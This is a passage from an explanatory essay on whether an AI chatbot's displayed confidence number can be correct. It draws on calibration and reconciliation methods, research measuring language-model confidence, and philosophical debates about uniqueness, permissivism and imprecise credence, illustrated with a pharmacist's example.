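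The process has to end because each correction lowers the Brier score. Suppose that a group contains a share $\mu$ of all answers and that its success rate exceeds the average displayed number by $\Delta$. Adding $\Delta$ to a number $f$ changes its squared gap from $(f-Y)^2$ to $(f+\Delta-Y)^2$. Averaged over the group, the improvement is

$$2\Delta\cdot\text{average}(Y-f)-\Delta^2 = 2\Delta^2-\Delta^2=\Delta^2,$$

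so the Brier score over all answers falls by exactly $\mu\Delta^2$. Since a Brier score can't go below zero, there is room for only a limited number of sizeable corrections.

In the pharmacist's record, the engineers start by displaying 75% for everyone. Pharmacists were right 84% of the time, so the engineers add 9 points to the pharmacists' displays, which lowers the Brier score by $0.3\times0.09^2$, or about 0.0024. The average display for rare drugs is now 75.45%, but the success rate is 60%, so they subtract 15.45 points there, which lowers the Brier score by another 0.0048. The average display is then half a point too low for pharmacists and 0.4 points too low overall. If the engineers tolerate errors of up to one point, they can stop. The display for a pharmacist who asks about a rare drug has moved from 75% to 84% and then to about 69%.

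The groups on the list do not single out this number, although it is close to the 70% in the narrowest group. The two other displays below also have averages that match the record exactly for pharmacists, for rare drugs and overall.

| Who asked about what | Answers | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, rare drug | 10 | 50% | 90% |
| Pharmacist, common drug | 290 | 85.2% | 83.8% |
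| Someone else, rare drug | 190 | 60.5% | 58.4% |
| Someone else, common drug | 510 | 75.1% | 75.9% |

Ten answers are a small part of every group on the list, so changing their confidence numbers by 40 points requires changing others by at most about two points. The engineers could add the ten to the list as their own group, but the success rate in that group might be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The 69% came from starting at 75% and adding the same amount to every answer in a group, which are reasonable choices but not part of the evidence.

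### Making two models agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) show in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that disagreement between two models can be used to test them. If the models differ a lot on a large number of cases, they can't both be right about that group, and measuring the success rate there refutes at least one of them.

Suppose the engineers have a fresh record with the same counts as the old one, and they count a gap of more than 10 points between the two designers' displays as a disagreement. The displays disagree on all 200 answers about rare drugs. The user display shows 84% on ten of these and 71% on the other 190, an average of 71.8%, while the subject display shows 60% on all of them. The actual success rate is 60%, which refutes the user display. The engineers subtract 11.8 points from the user display's numbers for rare drugs, which lowers its Brier score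 from 0.184 to 0.181. The two displays are now within 10 points of each other on 990 of the 1,000 answers.

Nothing in this depends on the details of the example. Let $\epsilon$ be the gap that counts as a disagreement, and suppose that two models disagree on a share $\alpha$ of all cases. Sort those cases by which model gives the higher number. At least one of the two piles contains a share of $\alpha/2$ or more. Within that pile the models' average predictions are more than $\epsilon$ apart, so the actual success rate must be at least $\epsilon/2$ away from one of them. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least

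$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha\epsilon^2}{8}.$$

The procedure, which Roth and colleagues call Reconcile, repeats this until the models disagree on less than a share $\alpha$ of cases. To make the proof work on samples they round each correction to a grid, which reduces the guaranteed gain to $\alpha\epsilon^2/16$. If the models start with Brier scores $B_1$ and $B_2$, the procedure therefore ends after at most

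$$\frac{16\,(B_1+B_2)}{\alpha\epsilon^2}$$

rounds. Every correction makes a model more accurate, so both sides have reason to accept the result. If somebody later proposes a third model, the engineers can run the procedure again. Roth and colleagues also show how to attach a single set of checked cases to a model so that outsiders can challenge it a very large number of times, by naming a group in which they think it is wrong.

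The cost is the hardest part to pin down. Suppose that both models start with a Brier score of 0.1 and that the aim is agreement within 5 points on 95% of cases. Without constant factors, the number of rounds scales as $0.1/0.05^3$, which is 800. In a refined analysis that reuses the same data from round to round, the number of checked cases needed for 95% certainty scales as

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.1}\,\ln 20}{0.05^{3.5}},$$

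or just under 34,000. These figures show how the cost grows, but they aren't budgets. With the factor of 16 and both models' starting errors included, the ceiling is 25,600 rounds, which is still no trouble for a computer. The constants matter much more for the data. Roth and colleagues' own explicit formula, with the same settings, requires about a billion checked cases to guarantee agreement on 90% of cases. That is a worst case from a simple proof, and real models may need far fewer, but 34,000 cases carry no such guarantee.

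The amount of data Reconcile requires does not grow with the detail in which the models describe each case. A model could use the position of every molecule in a patient's body, as Roth and colleagues put it, and the bound on the data needed would be the same, because Reconcile only measures success rates in large groups. Predictive multiplicity is so common in practice because engineers usually search for the best model of a fixed type, such as a decision tree of limited depth, and several models of that type can be about equally good. A model corrected by Reconcile need not be of that type, so it can be better than all of them.

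### What agreement leaves open

The procedure guarantees agreement, but forecasters can agree on a probability that is far from the true one. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God picked half the days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Weather records from the two worlds look alike, so no amount of past data on dates and rain can show which one we live in. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day have nothing to reconcile, but in the second world both are off by 50 percentage points every day.

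If two chatbots both displayed 75% on every answer, they would agree perfectly and Reconcile would never begin. It would take a better model to change their number. If a forecaster in the second world somehow predicted rain correctly on new days, everyone else would have to give up the 50%. Roth and colleagues think this makes the numbers objective to an extent, because people who accept the same data can't go on disagreeing widely. This limits what numbers people can display, but it doesn't supply a fact about each single answer for the number to match.

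The models will also still differ on a few people. Roth and colleagues call one of them Kasey. The procedure might guarantee that two models agree to within one point on 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%, and he wants to know why he should be content with agreement about everybody else. Roth and colleagues answer that they "can say nothing about Kasey's true individual probability". They promise that few people are in his position, which makes it practical for an institution to treat those people differently. It could refer them to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to them.

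In the running example, the pharmacist with the rare-drug question is in Kasey's position. After the correction, the displays still differ by more than 10 points only on the ten answers like hers, where one shows 72% and the other 60%. Sending her question to a human expert would be sensible. Giving her the benefit of the doubt is less straightforward, because a higher confidence number doesn't benefit her the way a lower insurance premium would benefit Kasey.

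Small groups can be in Kasey's position too. Roth and colleagues prove that after reconciliation, the models' average predictions for a group that makes up a share $\mu$ of all cases differ by at most $\alpha/\mu+\epsilon$. If $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are both 5%, the bound is 15 points for a group that makes up half of all cases. For the pharmacist's group, which is 1% of cases, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any disagreement.

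Agreement between two reconciled models also depends on the checked cases being representative of future ones. If a company builds its record from pharmacists' questions and then opens the chatbot to patients, the models may disagree about many of the new questions.

Unlimited data would bring more agreement. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1985 that if two computable forecasters are calibrated on every subset of cases a computer program could select, they must eventually agree, apart from a finite number of cases. Chang and colleagues draw on this line of work when they present Reconcile as a solution to the reference class problem. "Solution" seems too strong, because Dawid's result holds in the limit of endless data. Roth and colleagues note that two such forecasters may still differ substantially on any finite set, and a company's records are always finite.

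### Individual risk in medicine

Medical statisticians have argued about this for years because doctors use group statistics to treat individual patients. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviewed evidence that valid methods can produce very different risk estimates for the same patient, and argued that there is no unique way to divide a population's risk among its members.

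Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that, because of the reference class problem, truly individual risks do not exist. They distinguish estimation, model and applicability uncertainty. Estimation uncertainty, which is the problem with the ten answers, shrinks as the record grows. Model uncertainty comes from analysts' choices about which features to include and how to combine them. Applicability uncertainty concerns whether a model suits the patient and the place where a doctor wants to use it. More cases of the same kind do little to reduce the last two.

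Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025), propose reporting an effective sample size to show users how much evidence supports a particular prediction. This is roughly the number of patients just like this one whose average outcome would be as uncertain as the model's prediction. For the pharmacist's narrowest group, a plain success rate of 70% would have an effective sample size of ten. In their clinical dataset, several types of model performed about equally well overall but gave the same patients substantially different risks and effective sample sizes. The uncertainty for one patient could be large even when the model was built from a large sample. Riley and colleagues, in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, write that most clinical models report a single risk without any indication of its uncertainty,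 and argue that this should change.

An effective sample size accounts for only part of the uncertainty. If the engineers checked 100,000 answers instead of 1,000, the pharmacist's narrowest group would contain about 1,000 answers, and its rate would be accurate to within about 3 points. An analyst could then report that rate, or split those answers further by the drug's age or the length of the question, and the new groups might well have different rates. A pharmacist in another country, where the same drug may be common, would also have to decide whether she belonged in the group.

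## Does the AI hold one confidence of its own?

The record of past answers does not determine the pharmacist's number, but the system's own credence in its answer might still provide a true one. The system would need to have exactly one credence, and showing that a particular displayed number is false would also require a way to measure that credence.

### Three ways to get a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. The figure it gives is its stated confidence.

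Another method is the one that Fedorova and colleagues used, in which the model judges a proposed answer and the engineers compare its probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word. The true-or-false score is

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}.$$

If "True" has a probability of 66% and "False" has 22%, the score is 75%. The formula leaves out the other 12%, which belongs to words such as "Probably".

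Engineers can also put the same question to the model 16 times, sort the answers by meaning and count. If 12 of the 16 match the answer on the pharmacist's screen, its agreement rate is 75%. The answers vary because the model picks each word by a weighted lottery, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, changes the weights. If $x_k$ is the model's raw score for word $k$, the chance of picking that word is

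$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}.$$

Suppose that at $T=1$ a model answers "safe" 60% of the time and "unsafe" 40%. At $T=0.5$ the formula in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them, so "safe" comes up 69% of the time. The engineers have raised the agreement rate by 9 points without changing the model.

### One model, three readings

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, applied all three methods to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion adjustable weights. Theirs is a workshop paper, and workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conferences do. The model answered 1,500 short factual questions 16 times each, at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers sorted the confidence numbers into 20 bands and computed

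$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b)^2},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated method scores 0. They also measured how often a right answer got a higher number than a wrong one, which would happen half the time by luck.

| Method | Calibration error | Right answer outscores wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 55.9% |
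| True-or-false score | 0.700 | 59.6% |
| Agreement rate | 0.251 | 82.5% |

The stated confidence and the true-or-false score were close to 100% for nearly every answer, and a typical gap of 78 points means most of those answers were wrong. Agreement rates ranged across the whole scale. An answer that appeared in 6 of the 16 runs would have an agreement rate of 38%, while the model's stated confidence in it would probably be near 100%.

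The methods could disagree even if the AI has a credence to measure. Two of them might be bad measures of it and the agreement rate a fair one. If so, the agreement rates should at least behave like probabilities.

### Can one probability function fit the reports?

A probability function assigns one number to every claim, and those numbers have to obey certain rules. If exactly one of several answers is right, their probabilities add up to 100%. If one claim can be true only when another is, it can't be more probable than the other. When a set of confidence reports breaks these rules, no single probability function could have produced all of them.

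The stated confidences broke the rule about totals. Matta and colleagues added up the model's confidence in each different answer it gave to a question. On average, the totals differed from 100% by about 505 points, as would happen if the model gave six incompatible answers and claimed near certainty for each. For the true-or-false scores, the average difference was 413 points. Agreement rates can't break this rule, because the shares of 16 answers always add up to 100%.

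To test the rule about implication, the researchers used questions with two steps. One might ask in which country the inventor of a certain drug was born. The easier version supplies the inventor's name and asks only for the birthplace. Write $F$ for a right answer to the full question and $S$ for a right answer to the easier one. If $F$ guarantees $S$, then

$$P(S)=P(F)+P(S\text{ and not }F)\;\ge\;P(F).$$

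The answer to the full question implies the answer to the easier one, so it can't be more likely to be right. With 80% confidence in the full answer and 60% in the easier one, the probability that only the easier answer is right would have to be minus 20%. The agreement rates broke this rule on 31% of the questions, where they were higher for the full question than for the easier one.

The 31% probably overstates how incoherent the model is. Suppose the model is nearly sure that the inventor is someone else, whose birthplace it has seen in thousands of texts. It will be confident about the full question and much less confident once the prompt names the real inventor, an obscure chemist. A perfectly coherent person could react the same way, since the name is new evidence. In such a case $F$ doesn't guarantee $S$. Sampling noise also inflates the figure. If the long-run agreement rates on both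 versions were 75%, 16 samples of each would show higher agreement on the harder question about four times in ten. Noise doesn't explain large reversals well, though, and Matta and colleagues report that many were substantial.

When Matta and colleagues reworded a question, the agreement rate moved by about 16 points on average (0.163). But two sets of 16 answers to an identical question would differ by about 12 points on average from sampling alone if the long-run rate were 75%, and by 14 points if it were 50%. Matta and colleagues attribute the shift to the separate sampling for each wording. Their smaller test of nine other models is stronger evidence that wording matters, since the average spread between rewordings was about 50 points or more for six of them.

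Matta and colleagues point out that a model's reports can break a rule of probability either because its beliefs are incoherent or because the method fails to reveal them. In both cases, the reports can't all be probabilities from one function. But only incoherent beliefs would mean that the model has no single credence to report.

### Whose answer is it?

The confidence number also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They placed each of the four options either in the model's earlier message, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message, then asked for the model's confidence. The table shows how many percentage points more confident the model was when the answer appeared to be its own.

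| Method | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false score | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The researchers inserted every option into the transcript, including the three wrong ones, so the difference can't come from the models giving better answers than users. The stated percentage differed by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but by 35 for Qwen3 30B.

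As a practical remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. On the six open models, this cut the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. But a better calibrated number isn't necessarily the model's credence. The four options exclude one another, so the model's confidence in them should total no more than 100%. The average total was still between 135% and 243% when the options appeared to be the user's, compared with between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own. If the pharmacist pasted the answer she was given into a new message and asked about it, she might well see a lower number even though neither the drug nor the model had changed.

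### The displayed number is already a corrected one

Designers seldom have to choose among these raw numbers, because they usually correct them against checked answers, a step known as post-hoc recalibration. Besides displaying the past success rate of answers with the same raw score, they can use temperature scaling, which borrows the $T$ from the word lottery. It turns a raw score $p$ into $p'$ by

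$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and engineers choose the $T$ that makes the new numbers fit the checked answers best. A raw 99% becomes 91% if $T=2$ and 76% if $T=4$.

Recalibration is a problem for the view that the system's own credence is the true number. If the pharmacist's 80% is false because it departs from what the system "thinks", then a calibrated 75% that started as a raw 99% is false too. A defender of the view can reply that recalibration changes the number to fit the evidence, while an adjustment like the pharmacist's changes it to influence people. That difference matters, but anyone who gives this reply is now judging the number by the system's record on checked answers instead of by its credence. Engineers then have to decide which checked answers to use, and a correction based on the wrong task can make the numbers worse, as the PopQA correction did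 on MMLU.

Recalibration also can't add information that the raw score lacks. Both corrections keep answers in roughly the same order as the raw scores. The Qwen model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so a good correction would give a number close to the model's average accuracy for nearly every answer.

### Do language models have credences at all?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. Many of these scientists want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which makes sense only if there is an inner state to be honest about. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that such states exist. Some researchers have trained a small second network to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether the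 statement the model is processing is true, and this network does better than chance. Keeling and Street reply that an inner state can correlate with truth without being a degree of confidence.

They argue that even if the credences exist, the usual methods may miss them. A model picks its words partly at random, so a stated figure is one of several it could have written. They concede that people's reports also vary around their actual beliefs, and that a hundred reports may be a better guide than one.

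An agreement rate depends on the temperature, which the user sets. Keeling and Street think the most defensible temperature is the one used in training, usually $T=1$. By that standard, the 0.5 that Matta and colleagues used distorts the result. Even at $T=1$, Keeling and Street knew of no explanation for why the spread of a model's answers should reveal its confidence.

A different objection to the true-or-false score is that it uses the model's probabilities for words, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a claim. Engineers can add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "absolutely", but it is unclear what to do with a model that gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", since a 12% chance of writing "probably" is not a 12% credence in any claim. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

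Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for belief in a language model. The reports that Matta and colleagues collected do poorly on coherence. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement don't commit them to denying that AI systems have minds. With two co-authors, they later criticised arguments that try to debunk AI mentality, in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025).

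### The case for a belief that the methods measure badly

People also contradict themselves when they put numbers on their beliefs, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Perhaps a language model also has a usable belief that most measurement methods distort.

Some methods work well in the right conditions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement rates at $T=1$ are well calibrated for base models, which have learned only to predict text. The paper's theory is that training should already have removed calibration errors. If a base model gave 70% of its probability to its top answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions, and training rewards such improvements. The argument assumes that the model can predict which answer it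 will give before it starts writing.

This partly provides the account that Keeling and Street found missing. It explains why agreement rates match success rates, but not why they would match a mental state. The explanation also fails for most of the systems people use. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration breaks when a base model is trained further to become a chatbot, and when the model reasons in writing before it answers.

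Asking a model for its confidence has become more reliable with the best models. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time. The researchers accept that a stated number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

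The strongest evidence for a single belief comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 that shows up imperfectly in everything the model does. In each of three domains they took 500 cases and gave nine models 16 prompts about each case. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the villain in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with two possible results. Three of the prompts asked how probable the outcome was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

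$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=\alpha+\beta\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta>0,$$

so a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. They then estimated $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, predictions based on one hidden number put pairs of responses in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the most capable models tested, also acted close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the same choice as a bet.

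Smolin and Wilder's results are compatible with those of Matta and colleagues, because Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model treats one unknown consistently across 16 prompts, while Matta and colleagues tested whether its confidence is consistent across related questions. The own-answer effect arises when models judge their own answers, but Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, players and experiments. Smolin and Wilder's main test also doesn't show that $z$ is a good number to display, because a belief can predict behaviour well while being far too high.

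Smolin and Wilder don't answer Keeling and Street directly. Keeling and Street use "credence" for an inner state that causes behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all of their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. That may not matter much for adjusted confidence. If one number predicts nearly everything a system does about a claim, it can fairly be called the system's confidence in that claim.

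But it may not belong to the system as a whole. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had each of two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. If the pharmacist pressed the button again, the system could reason differently and arrive at a different credence.

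This also allows a more charitable reading of the six near-certain answers. Six colleagues who are each sure of a different answer can each be coherent, and separate conversations with a model may be more like six colleagues than like one person who changes their mind. Matta and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that a person questioned in two conversations is still bound by the rules of probability. But a person remembers the first conversation, and a language model normally doesn't.

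A designer who wanted to display the system's own confidence would therefore have to choose between the credence from the pharmacist's conversation and an average over conversations she will never see. Treating the whole spread of credences as the system's confidence would give an imprecise credence, which is a range instead of a single number.

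## Does rational belief require a single number?

Even if the groups in the record disagree and the system has no fixed credence, the pharmacist's answer could still have a true confidence number, namely the credence that the evidence supports. Philosophers disagree about whether all careful people would reach the same credence from that evidence.

### One right credence

Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude towards any claim. Roger White, its best-known defender, argued for it in 2005. If credences are exact numbers, the thesis implies that the evidence about the pharmacist's answer supports a single number, perhaps 72%. Someone who concludes 65% or 80% would then have weighed the evidence wrongly, even if nobody can find the mistake.

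White argues that belief becomes arbitrary if the same evidence can allow opposite beliefs. Suppose the evidence in a trial allows a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he isn't. The juror would have no reason to study the evidence, because he could take a pill that gave him one of the two beliefs at random and his belief would be rational either way. White finds this absurd and concludes that the evidence can't allow both. Other defenders of a single rational answer start from the reasons people have for wanting one another to be rational. For example, a doctor can rely on a careful colleague's reading of a clinical trial without repeating the work, and that makes most sense if careful readers of the same trial reach the same view.

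But something has to pick out the one right number, and the rules of probability don't do it. Bayesians, who treat belief as a matter of credences that change by a fixed rule as evidence arrives, can start with a guess $R$ for a group's success rate and a weight $m$, the number of checked answers that the guess is worth. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, a standard Bayesian estimate of the rate is

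$$\frac{k+mR}{n+m}.$$

The table shows this calculation for pharmacists who asked about rare drugs, with $m=40$ and starting guesses from the broader groups. The last column shows the results if the group had 1,000 answers instead of ten, with the same success rate.

| Starting guess | After 7 right out of 10 | After 700 right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (rare drugs) | 62.0% | 69.6% |
| 75% (all answers) | 74.0% | 70.2% |
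| 84% (pharmacists) | 81.2% | 70.5% |

All these estimates obey the rules of probability. A defender of uniqueness can point out that more evidence would almost eliminate the disagreement. But the pharmacist's engineers have only ten answers, and uniqueness implies that at most one number in the middle column is right.

### Several reasonable credences

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism, the view that at least some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational response. Uniqueness is the opposing view that every body of evidence allows only one. One of Schoenfield's examples is the claim that more than three hundred elephants exist. Everyone should be very confident of it, but uniqueness for exact credences implies that one real number, to every decimal place, is the right level of confidence. She finds it mysterious what could make that number right.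 The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would fix such numbers, but she thinks he failed. If so, a defender of uniqueness has to accept a vast number of unexplained facts about rational credence.

Schoenfield's other example is someone who has seen only black ravens. If uniqueness is true, it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black after some exact number of sightings. She doubts that the abilities involved in reasoning well, such as drawing inferences and spotting bad arguments, would let anyone recognise that this number is, say, 28. It is just as hard to see how those abilities would let the pharmacist's engineers work out that a starting guess is worth 40 answers and not 30.

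A permissivist faces a version of the same difficulty. If 80% is a reasonable credence in the pharmacist's answer and 20% isn't, the reasonable numbers must stop somewhere, and the stopping point looks as hard to explain as a single right number. Permissivists can say that the boundary is vague, but then their opponents can say that the one right credence is vague too. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* raises a related objection, that permissivists can't explain when evidence is permissive or how permissive it is. Nearly everyone agrees that 50% is the only reasonable credence in heads for a coin they know is fair. The formula above suggests a partial explanation, since knowing that the coin is fair leaves no starting guess to choose, but it doesn't explain how many starting guesses are reasonable when there is a choice.

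Permissivism gets its everyday appeal from disagreement among experts. Schoenfield borrows a case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen in which palaeontologists rationally reach different conclusions from the same evidence about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman points out that two people rarely share all their evidence, since each brings a lifetime of other experience. Schoenfield replies that the evidence that matters about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that all the experts can read. If everything in a person's life counted as relevant, she adds, nobody could say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio. The two designers in the running example could tell each other everything relevant they know, including anything one of them might have learned working in a pharmacy. If they still disagreed, a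 difference in evidence would be a less plausible explanation.

Schoenfield answers White's pill argument by appealing to epistemic standards, the rules by which a person gets from evidence to belief. For a Bayesian, these include choices like $R$ and $m$. She holds that several sets of standards are reasonable, and that people are confident that their own set leads them to the truth. Such a juror has a reason to study the evidence, because the pill would give him a belief without using his standards. Simpson (2017) argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* that this doesn't remove the arbitrariness, since the juror could just as reasonably have had other standards. Simpson instead defends permissivism by tying the standards a person should use to their cognitive abilities.

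The pill argument works best against extreme permissivism, which allows two people with the same evidence to believe opposite claims. Even there, *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* reconstructs White's arguments and concludes that they fail. The rival numbers for the pharmacist's answer, from 60% to 84%, are all above half, so accepting them all as rational requires only the milder credal permissivism, which allows different degrees of confidence. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, which rejects the extreme thesis, calls the credal version "extremely popular" in contemporary epistemology.

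Thomas Kelly, in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014), defends permissivism partly by appeal to what people want from their beliefs. Two people might agree that the evidence favours the Democrat in an election, but one has a credence of 70% because she cares more about believing truths, and the other has 60% because he cares more about avoiding errors. This explanation seems to conflict with the Brier score, under which people expect their best score from their own credence. The person at 70% would expect to do worse at 60%, however much she dislikes errors. Caution could still affect which starting guess people choose, but it gives them no reason to adjust a credence they already have. Kelly's explanation also concerns goals such as truth, whereas the designers who raise 75% to 80% want pharmacists to stop rejecting good advice.

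In 2018 the philosopher Ginger Schultheis objected that permissivism allows credences that nobody should keep. Suppose the reasonable numbers run from about 60% to about 84% and nobody knows exactly where they end. A designer whose credence is 84% risks being irrational. Moving to 72% would remove the risk, since 72% is reasonable whenever 84% is, and in some cases where 84% isn't. The philosopher Darren Bradley replies that the argument depends on whether people should be certain that their own credences are rational. A designer who is certain that 84% is rational has nothing to gain by moving.

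### A range instead of a number

The philosopher James Joyce, one of the main defenders of imprecise credence, holds that unspecific evidence calls for a range of numbers. Suppose an urn contains coins with all sorts of biases, and you know nothing about the mix. You might have a 50% credence that a coin from the urn will land heads, just as you would for a coin you knew to be fair, although you know far less about the urn. The usual way to reach 50% is to treat every bias as equally likely, but that also commits you to a 10% credence that the coin's long-run rate of heads is between 40% and 50%, which nothing you know about the urn supports.

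Joyce compares an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each have an exact credence. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled opinion where they differ. In the pharmacist's case, one member might start from the rate for rare drugs and reach 62%, while another starts from the rate for pharmacists and reaches 81%. If the other members fall between these two, they all agree that the answer is more likely right than wrong. They disagree about whether it is more than 75% likely to be right, so the person has no settled opinion on that.

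Defenders of exact credences reply that one number can reflect the amount of evidence too, because a credence that rests on more evidence moves less when new cases arrive. Someone who starts at 75% with $m=40$ and then sees 7 right answers out of 10 reaches 74%, and ten more answers, all wrong, would lower their credence to 62%. If they had instead seen 700 right answers out of 1,000, the same ten mistakes would lower it by less than a point. But a user who sees only "74%" can't tell how much evidence it rests on.

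The range also depends on who sits on the committee. If some members give their starting guess a weight of 10,000 answers, the committee's estimates still range from about 61% to 83% after 700 right answers out of 1,000. If that weight has no upper limit, no amount of data narrows the range much. Somebody has to exclude the members with the largest weights, which raises the same question as choosing a single $m$.

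Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argued in 2010 that ranges lead to bad choices. The bets below adapt his example. The pharmacist knows that a colleague will offer her both bets, one straight after the other, on whether the answer on her screen is right.

| Bet | If the answer is right | If it is wrong | Worth taking if her credence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | She wins $30 | She loses $70 | above 70% |
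| Against the answer | She loses $25 | She wins $75 | below 75% |
| Both | She wins $5 | She wins $5 | any number |

The bet for the answer is worth taking at any credence above 70%, and the bet against it at any credence below 75%, so a pharmacist with an exact credence takes at least one of them. Now suppose that her credence is the range from 60% to 84%. The bet for the answer is not worth taking at 60%, and the bet against it is not worth taking at 84%. A common rule for ranges lets her refuse any bet that looks bad at some number in her range, so she may refuse both and miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

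A defender of ranges could add a rule that anyone who refuses the first bet must accept the second. Elga objects that refusing the first bet changes neither the bettor's evidence nor what she could win or lose on the second. He concludes that a rational credence is an exact number.

Susanna Rinard replied in 2015 that when the committee disagrees about a bet, it is indeterminate whether taking it is the right choice. Every member thinks the pharmacist should have taken at least one of the two bets, though they disagree about which. Refusing both is therefore a mistake under Rinard's rule, which doesn't require an exact credence. Sarah Moss compares such choices to moral dilemmas, in which people can reasonably change their minds. On her view, the pharmacist may refuse the first bet because she sides with the members at 60%, then refuse the second because she now sides with those at 84%. A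 defender of exact credences can reply that the pharmacist still gives up $5 she could have had for certain.

Elga's argument concerns bets, but chatbot users face much the same problem. If the screen shows "60% to 84%" and a pharmacist needs 75% before she acts, she can't tell from the range whether to act. She could decide from a single number, though on Joyce's view that number would be more precise than the evidence supports.

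### Probabilities with a stated condition

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, changes what counts as a complete probability. He holds that every probability is the probability of something given something else, just as every speed is relative to something. A train passenger can be still relative to the seat and moving at 90 miles an hour relative to the platform, and nobody asks which speed is the real one. In the pharmacist's record,

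$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pharmacist})=0.84,\qquad P(\text{right}\mid\text{rare drug})=0.60,$$

and the two statements don't compete, because they have different conditions. "The answer is 84% likely to be right" looks like a rival to "the answer is 60% likely to be right" only because both leave out the condition.

Textbooks usually define a conditional probability as a ratio of two unconditional ones:

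$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(B)}.$$

If conditional probability were defined as a ratio of unconditional probabilities, the unconditional ones would come first, and people could ask for a claim's true unconditional probability. Hájek instead treats conditional probability as the basic notion.

This removes the apparent contradiction, but the pharmacist still doesn't know which condition to use when she decides whether to act on the answer. Hájek concedes that this epistemological problem remains. The natural advice is to condition on everything she knows, which takes her back to the group with ten answers or to an even smaller one.

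### Probabilities as the output of a method

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that specifying the condition still doesn't determine a single probability. Hájek suggested that frequentists, who define probabilities as frequencies in groups, could at least state the probability that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. Höltgen replies that two mortality tables can describe Smith identically and give him different chances of living to 61. Likewise, for the description "a pharmacist asked about a rare drug", the plain success rate gives 70%, the engineers' step-by-step correction gives 69%, and the Bayesian formula gives anything from 62% to 81%, depending on the starting guess.

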